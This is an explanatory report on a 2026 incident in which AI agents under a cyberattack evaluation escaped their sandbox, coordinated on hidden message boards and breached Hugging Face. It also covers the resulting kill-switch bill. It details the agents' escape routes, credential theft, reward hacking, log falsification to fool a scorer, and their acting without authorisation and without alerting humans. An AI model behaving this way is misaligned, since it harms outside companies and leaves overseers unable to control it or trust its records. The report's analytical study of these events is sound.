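# OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the AI Kill Switch Act

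## What are the basic facts of the incident and the bill?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks escaped their isolated test environment, reached the public internet and broke into the live production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the models to do this. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives, citing the intrusion as one of their reasons. The bill would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the federal government order a shutdown.

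### The companies and the models

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models behind it. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) describes Hugging Face as a platform for hosting models and datasets. Developers upload them, and other people download them or run them there. By September the chip maker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI's models targeted the platform because they inferred that a site with so many datasets might also hold the answers to their test.

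Two OpenAI models took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's post of 26 August, attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, had a smaller role, and the copy under test ran with fewer safeguards than the public one.

Both models were working as agents. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and take many steps on its own towards a task. While a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, an agent with a hard task can run a command, read the result and try something else, for hours if its operator allows it.

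### Testing for cyberattack skill

Before releasing a model, a developer runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, to help decide what protections it needs. Released models are trained to refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If these safeguards are active during a test of cyberattack skill, a model that could break into a server but refuses to try gets the same score as one that lacks the ability. OpenAI gave essentially this reason in its technical report on the incident. It ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to estimate their maximum ability.

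A test of attack skill with those filters in place would largely measure the filters. Hugging Face's own experience gives some idea of how much they catch. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

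Removing them makes safety depend much more on containment. OpenAI runs these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep the programs inside them away from other systems and the internet. Its sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions and limit what those actions can affect. The isolation was not total, because agents often need to install ordinary software packages to do their work, and OpenAI supplied these through a service on its internal network. That service turned out to contain zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone exploits them, so no fix exists yet and defenders have no particular reason to look for them.

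Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, explains why a test could lead to an attack on another company. OpenAI's August post describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to raise its score by collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Most reward hacks in current models are nearly as mundane. For example, a model may find the answer on a public website. OpenAI counts the Hugging Face intrusion as the same kind of behaviour on a far larger scale, in which agents broke into systems to look for solutions to their test.

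### What ExploitGym measures

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that appeared in May 2026. Researchers at four academic institutions designed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

The benchmark measures how well an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack, called an exploit. In each task in the published version, the agent receives a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then build an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) stressed in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the benchmark is therefore not about discovering flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes it more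 loosely, as a measure of both discovering and exploiting them.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks drawn from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and 185 from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a secret value that it can reach only by breaking the program's security. To catch cheating, a second AI agent also reads the record of the attempt and checks that the first one used the flaw it was given, not some easier way in.

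Wang and colleagues also switched the safeguards off, for the same reason as OpenAI. With a limit of two hours per task and the programs' standard defences disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, about 13%. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Turning the defences back on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero. GPT-5.5 needed an average of about 375 calls to the model per task.

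Those scores were soon out of date. OpenAI reported in August that, before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, so at least one model had at some point answered each of the other 700 correctly. These figures are not comparable with the May scores, which come from one model at a time under a fixed limit. OpenAI's number pools every model and attempt, and its in-house version of the grader did not check whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Still, the tasks that remained by July were especially hard, and some may have no known solution.

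### The sponsors and their bill

Ted Lieu represents part of Los Angeles County. He has a degree in computer science, which he mentioned in the statement announcing the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* noted that he co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI. In the previous Congress he also co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership, which he takes up in January.

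Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, had introduced a related bill in late June, before the intrusion. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lieu stressed their political differences in an August article, calling himself a progressive and Moran a conservative.

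Their AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies that earn large revenues from very expensive AI models to maintain the technical ability to cut off access to those models and shut them down. The companies would also have to report serious failures, which the bill calls "covered incidents", to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. After a covered incident, DHS, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order the company to restrict or shut down the model. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

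When the sponsors introduced the bill, no federal statute required an AI developer to keep a shutdown capability. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) made this the central argument for the bill. The sponsors had an interest in finding a gap in the law, but other sources are consistent with their claim. Roll Call reported in the same week that Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, leaving the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes. A January tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The tracker is selective and predates the incident by six months, so it is only supporting evidence.

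The government had some power over AI models. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. In his August article, Lieu cites this as proof that officials had to improvise with a trade law never designed for AI emergencies. Companies had no legal duty to stop their models, whether or not they were able to. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July although no statute required it to.

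### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The House then refers it to the committee responsible for the subject, which for H.R. 9917 is the Committee on Homeland Security. The committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full House, but most bills end in committee without any action. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass it too, and the chambers must agree on a single text if their versions differ. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

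All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The present one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Any unfinished bill lapses that day, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start again. Even bills that look uncontroversial can use up much of that time. Another AI bill that went to the same House committee would only require DHS to assess how terrorists might use generative AI. According to the tracking site Congress Docket, it was introduced on 27 February 2025, left committee on 3 September and reached the Senate on 20 November, after almost nine months.

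H.R. 9917 was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu was hoping to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Even if the president signed the bill, it would not bind any company straight away, because the duty to keep a shutdown capability would come from detailed rules that the bill instructs DHS to write within 90 days.

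### Timeline

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bears a date earlier than either company's disclosure. The September inquiry came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reach the public internet | OpenAI |
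| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI |
| 13 July | Date stamped on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act | U.S. House of Representatives |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose, and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; the next day it connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company | OpenAI |
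| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role | OpenAI |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | OpenAI |
| 10 September | News breaks that Hawley has written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open a Senate inquiry | Axios |
| Late November | H.R. 9917 remains in the House Homeland Security Committee | Broadband Breakfast |

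## What did OpenAI's models do, and how were they stopped?

Between May and July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models repeatedly got past the limits of their sandboxes. They took over a server inside OpenAI, used it to reach the internet, and from 11 to 13 July gained administrative control over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face removed them without knowing whose they were. OpenAI stopped its tests six days later, after an alert about its own network, and shut down the research model and related models over the following ten days.

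Most of the detail comes from a technical report published on 26 August by OpenAI, which ran the agents. Two other accounts provide a partial check. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its platform logs and from records it recovered from the attackers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and they did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

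### Warning signs, May to early July

The weak point was the internal server that supplied agents with software packages, which ran a product called Artifactory. The server was meant to keep agents isolated, but it could reach the internet to fetch packages, so it connected agents that had no internet access to the outside world. Many agents also shared one login to the server, which connected them to each other.

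On 8 May, during a training run, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a workaround, the agent attacked the package server to try to get the files. The attack failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, used the same server to post a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own. They could do so with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a security flaw.

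By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them make the package server send requests to the internet for them, and they exploited it partly with information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, in unrelated research, agents with supervised web access found six exposed tokens, which work much like passwords, for other people's Hugging Face accounts. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems, which came more than six weeks later.

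OpenAI described these events at the Black Hat security conference in August. Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to this chronology, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. This was apparently the internal-only research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. It learned to work in an environment where the message board and the unauthorised route to the internet already existed.

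On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test found a previously unknown flaw in the package server that let them turn their ordinary login into an administrator's. They created a lasting account and, over the following days, installed scripts that let them run commands on the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

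This early warning is the hardest to excuse because the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents kept going for another week, until their traffic caused an outage on the package server late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found the unauthorised account and the scripts. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. New research workloads no longer received the shared login, and the rebuilt server blocked the route to administrator rights. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

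Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in late May and responders had described it on 27 June. They repaired a compromised server, but nobody addressed how agents on separate tasks had learned to work together, and similar agents went back to the same kind of task.

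### The break-in at Hugging Face

The rebuilt server contained the agents for about two days. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. By that afternoon, agents had also found a new way to leave each other messages on the server.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them joined the main message board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators' data missed a small part of the activity, and because there was so much activity that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Even so, the scale is clear, and it helps explain the speed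 of what followed, because when one agent found a password or a flaw, hundreds of others could use it.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out through the package server instead.

The same day, agents took over an application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. One of Modal's customers had put the application online to run CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. The agents used the application as their base outside OpenAI and launched the attack on Hugging Face from there.

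Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from this base. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from those logs and the company's own records. An accompanying replay by Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. This count covers only the actions that investigators could recover, and it includes a good deal of preparation from before the agents entered any Hugging Face system. Activity peaked on 11 July, which agrees with the peak that Wijk and colleagues found in the message board.

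On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the message board. The credentials belonged to ordinary users. They let the agents upload to the platform but did not give them access to the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in that processing. A production server opened the file and returned some of its secrets, including credentials for the production environment. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board. That afternoon, agents exploited a second flaw in the same part of the platform, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server.

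The intrusion then spread quickly. An agent wrote a small control program and installed it on the servers it could reach. The program read its instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and sent results back the same way. In the evening, an agent gained root access (full control of the operating system) on a production machine. Around midnight, another stolen credential gave the agents an administrator's view of a cluster, a group of servers managed as one system. By early Sunday, they were starting their own programs with high privileges in other connected clusters.

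According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Weak separation inside Hugging Face probably helped them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) mentions one shared credential with the highest administrative rights. In total, the agents ran code on 41 production servers.

The agents spent much of Sunday collecting more credentials from production servers in four cloud regions. These included credentials for databases, Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and its code repositories, and keys to dozens of outside services. The agents also downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. Late that night they used a stolen key to connect their base at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. In the first hours of 13 July they downloaded four private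 code repositories.

In one of the attack's last steps, agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change Hugging Face's code and triggered the automatic process that checks such proposals. A malicious change to Hugging Face's products could have reached many of the developers who use them, but the proposal was never merged or released. Hugging Face checked its published packages and the software images it runs and found them clean.

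### What the agents took and what they left alone

The known loss of customer data was small given how much access the agents had. According to the summary of Hugging Face's post-mortem, reproduced by security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read technical data about searches on the dataset server, but no other customer records. Hugging Face also reported in its first disclosure that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

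Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the data the agents took as limited. Hugging Face had an interest in reassuring its customers, but OpenAI worked from different records, those of its own agents. The two companies shared findings during the investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully separate inquiries would have been.

The agents also risked exposing stolen material by storing it in public Hugging Face datasets. They encrypted some of it, such as a private CyberGym archive that they split into five parts, but one agent copied rows from a private dataset directly into a public one, where outsiders could have found them. Neither company has reported that any did.

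The agents also used four accounts on four services run by other companies, according to an OpenAI update on 28 July. They used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage. They only read from the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face.

The August report describes two cases in more detail. One is the CyberGym application at Modal. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. The other involved a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Agents found a login for one of its users in a public archive of leaked text, and kept stolen credentials and attack files in that user's account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of further harm to Organization 1. The agents also sent some of their traffic through free web tools, such as screenshot services, without breaking into them. On OpenAI's evidence, Hugging Face was the only outside company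 whose own systems the agents compromised.

### Which model did what

Agents running on the internal-only research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and only a few of its staff used it. One agent running on the model carried out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face, while others reproduced its techniques or extended its access. Agents running on the model also compromised the application at Modal and reached Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private code and internal messaging platform.

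GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents also posted on the message board. One confirmed that some exposed Hugging Face logins worked and used them to create a repository. Another reproduced an attack that the research model's agents had already developed and ran code on a different production server. It obtained temporary credentials for that machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to read more widely. A third copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth used a stolen credential to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. At Organization 1, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent added a label to an existing repository.

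After OpenAI removed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the model, which was already available to the public, ran code on a Hugging Face production server by following a path that a different model had found. OpenAI does not report that GPT-5.6 Sol found a way in by itself, and nothing in the record shows whether it could have.

### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise. Several signals taken together revealed the compromise. Staff closed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists. The last agent action in the company's reconstruction was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July.

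Detection was slow relative to the attack. The agents ran their first command on Saturday afternoon and still had access on Monday. Hugging Face has not published exactly when a person first responded. But the repairs it listed include an alert system that now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the old one had not worked well enough over the weekend.

Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents in two separate batches stopped working at the same point early on 12 July, a day before the intrusion ended. They could not establish why. This may have helped Hugging Face by chance, but the company's own containment still mattered, because the remaining agents went on to steal the source code.

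OpenAI played no part in stopping the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. The company's ExploitGym tests were still running at the time.

### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself throughout this period. From 9 July, some tried to replace a trusted software image used in the tests with their own. They put the substitute on the package server, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to take over the package server a second time and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials.

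OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the chain of events that led into Hugging Face, but one of them eventually exposed the agents. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's access rights. Nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face at that point.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the worst damage to OpenAI's systems happened during that time. Agents used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of the package server's container and take over the machine it ran on. They gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They used other stolen credentials to open connections that may have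 exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to the internet.

A third model, another internal-only one, also took part in this. It came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, but its later training was different. In a separate test run, its agents found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The usual count of two models is correct for the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out this third model's actions inside OpenAI.

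After the break-ins, an agent solved its task in the intended way. At 17:34, three minutes before responders started to shut the runs down, it developed a working exploit for its assigned program and captured the flag.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. OpenAI reported damage to its research environment, which was bad enough that it completely rebuilt the compromised cluster and the database and storage behind it.

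### Tracing the link and shutting down the models

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files from the account at Organization 1, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials.

Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. As Willison pointed out, this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI's own monitoring had uncovered only part of the evidence, and Hugging Face had the rest. By then, a week had passed since the last recorded action against Hugging Face.

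OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all that day. It initially cut off all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and later removed the package server from that environment.

Shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of internal-only research models and had locked down the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop after the first shutdown. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. The checkpoint had been getting little use.

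The simplest explanation for these dates is that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its research models were running and needed at least three attempts to find them all. OpenAI then moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. None of the shutdowns OpenAI describes applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did stop the tests in which that model had run with reduced safeguards.

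## Why did the models attack Hugging Face, and were they "rogue"?

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought its data would help them pass their test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Whether that makes them "rogue" depends on what the word means. They went against OpenAI's intentions and escaped its sandbox, and some tried to deceive automated checks. But no published evidence shows that they had hostile aims of their own.

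### What the agents hoped to find

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and broke in to get them. The August reports complicate this account, because by then it was clear that most of the agents already had the answer.

According to Wijk and colleagues, agents on the message board took about four hours to find a way to work out the flag (the secret value that counts as the answer) for any task without breaking anything. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's grader did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But some had read about that check in the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed that OpenAI would run it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI was not running, and OpenAI reports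 that this work did not improve their scores.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. On 9 July an agent noticed a restricted dataset on the site that held records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, the related benchmark. It asked on the message board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. The agents hoped that records like these would show how the scoring worked, so they could make a cheat look legitimate.

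Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Still, "stealing the answers" only roughly describes what most agents were doing. Some agents thought Hugging Face might be hosting part of the test, and the investigators could not work out why.

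### Why they went so far

OpenAI traces the behaviour to reward hacking, tasks that could not be done as set, training for persistence, and communication between agents. The spreadsheet task of 8 May shows how the first three combined. It depended on online files that the agent could not open, so the agent had no honest way to finish it. A person would probably have reported that the files were missing. The agent kept trying, and it attacked the package server because that was one of the few things it could reach.

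Training can make this kind of response more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a task can't be done within the rules and the grader gives no credit for saying so, only attempts that break the rules can earn a reward. OpenAI found cases where this happened. One agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specific "updated" time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine, and earned a reward by changing the time.

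In another case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, obtained the original and copied it, which also earned a reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal-only research model. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which suggests that its earlier training didn't reward these behaviours enough.

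ExploitGym then gave these models many tasks on which they were likely to get stuck. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents mostly turned to the board when the intended route had failed, so they were not cheating indiscriminately.

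OpenAI gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its customers can buy, to measure the most its models could do. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more chances to come across the board, but OpenAI also found that agents turned to riskier methods as they went on.

The models probably also learned to write to one another during training. OpenAI trains them to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

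Once on the board, agents began to adopt each other's goals. One was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that its task did not permit this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that ran risky experiments for the group, giving up their own chance of passing.

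OpenAI concedes that missing safeguards contributed too. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, which covered many training runs but not the tests during which the attack happened. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These results are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, when it already knew what to look for.

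### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI gave the team the messages from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

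To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found a definite or likely author for 99. They searched the transcripts using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

Their findings soon reached Congress. In a letter to Sam Altman on 2 September, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar (2026) wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board, that about 700 had joined the attack and that none had alerted a human. Both numbers match the investigators' estimates. Their search also found no agent that tried to alert a human, though between three and six considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach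 a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board, where only other agents would read them.

Casar also wrote that the agents recognised their conduct as out of bounds. This is well supported, though by a smaller sample. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this recognition and found that agents often described their own or others' behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

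Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack joined in. A few refused. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have been social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A more typical agent acknowledged the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

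### Four meanings of "rogue"

Fortune published *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) the day after OpenAI's disclosure. A day later, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, Lieu warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". People use "rogue" to mean at least four things, and the evidence differs for each: acting against the operator's intent, escaping confinement, concealing conduct, and having hostile aims.

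The agents clearly acted against their operator's intent. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program and warned that any other method would fail. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Nolan a more forgiving interpretation, saying that the model had followed the goal OpenAI set in the cleverest way it could think of, without deviating from it. This fairly describes the agents that were trying to pass their own tests. It fits less well with those that sacrificed their tests for the group, or with the one that said it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But he was speaking a month before this evidence came out, and even those agents were mostly helping others pass the same test.

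They also escaped confinement when they reached the internet, which let them act on other computers. But OpenAI has not reported that either model copied itself to a machine outside the company. OpenAI could still shut both down, although it did not find the last copy of the research model's family until 29 July. Nolan pointed out that a model its developer could no longer find or switch off would be a different and harder problem.

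The evidence on concealment is mixed. Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, though Casar's letter describes the purpose as "to avoid detection", which could suggest that the agents were hiding from people. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies.

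The agents rarely tried to deceive humans. In the clearest case, an agent gave its malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The agents mostly concealed things from software, and mostly to get a passing score. This is only partly reassuring, because developers increasingly rely on automated monitors to watch their models, and an agent willing to deceive a scorer might also deceive a monitor.

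The agents showed little sign of hostile aims. They gained extensive access to Hugging Face and used it mainly to look for material connected with their test. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no evidence of scheming, by which he meant a model pretending to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that their own searches for severe deception had so far found nothing notable.

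This is not conclusive, for two reasons, though neither is evidence that the agents were hostile. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 had a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, so many wanted access for more than the task at hand. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the reading, and it may have made the agents look better than they were.

### Containment failure or misalignment?

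Some of the disagreement about whether the models were "rogue" is about whether the fault lay in the sandbox or in the models themselves. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developer or user did not intend. Reward hacking is always misalignment by that definition, so it is more useful to ask how much of the incident reward hacking explains.

There is a good case for calling the incident a containment failure. OpenAI chose a test that, by its own description, prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and it removed the filters that would have stopped them. It is hardly surprising that a model attacked computers under those conditions. OpenAI was responsible for keeping the attacks inside the sandbox, but it connected the sandboxes to a vulnerable server, left its best monitoring off and let the tests continue after a warning in June. Casar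 likewise blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". OpenAI's finding about the ChatGPT instructions also supports this view, because behaviour that falls more than a hundredfold in a different set-up is not a fixed trait of the model.

But containment can't explain the spreadsheet task, in which the agent attacked a server though nobody had asked it to hack anything. The agent with the social media post did much the same. Even in ExploitGym, where OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a particular program, many of them understood that this did not permit them to attack another company. The behaviour had also grown more common during training, before these tests began.

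OpenAI itself accepts the label, calling the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". The outlier claim is less convincing, because most of the circumstances were not rare individually, even if this exact combination may have been. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done so too. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, told Nolan that recent models are more inclined than their predecessors to "cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal".

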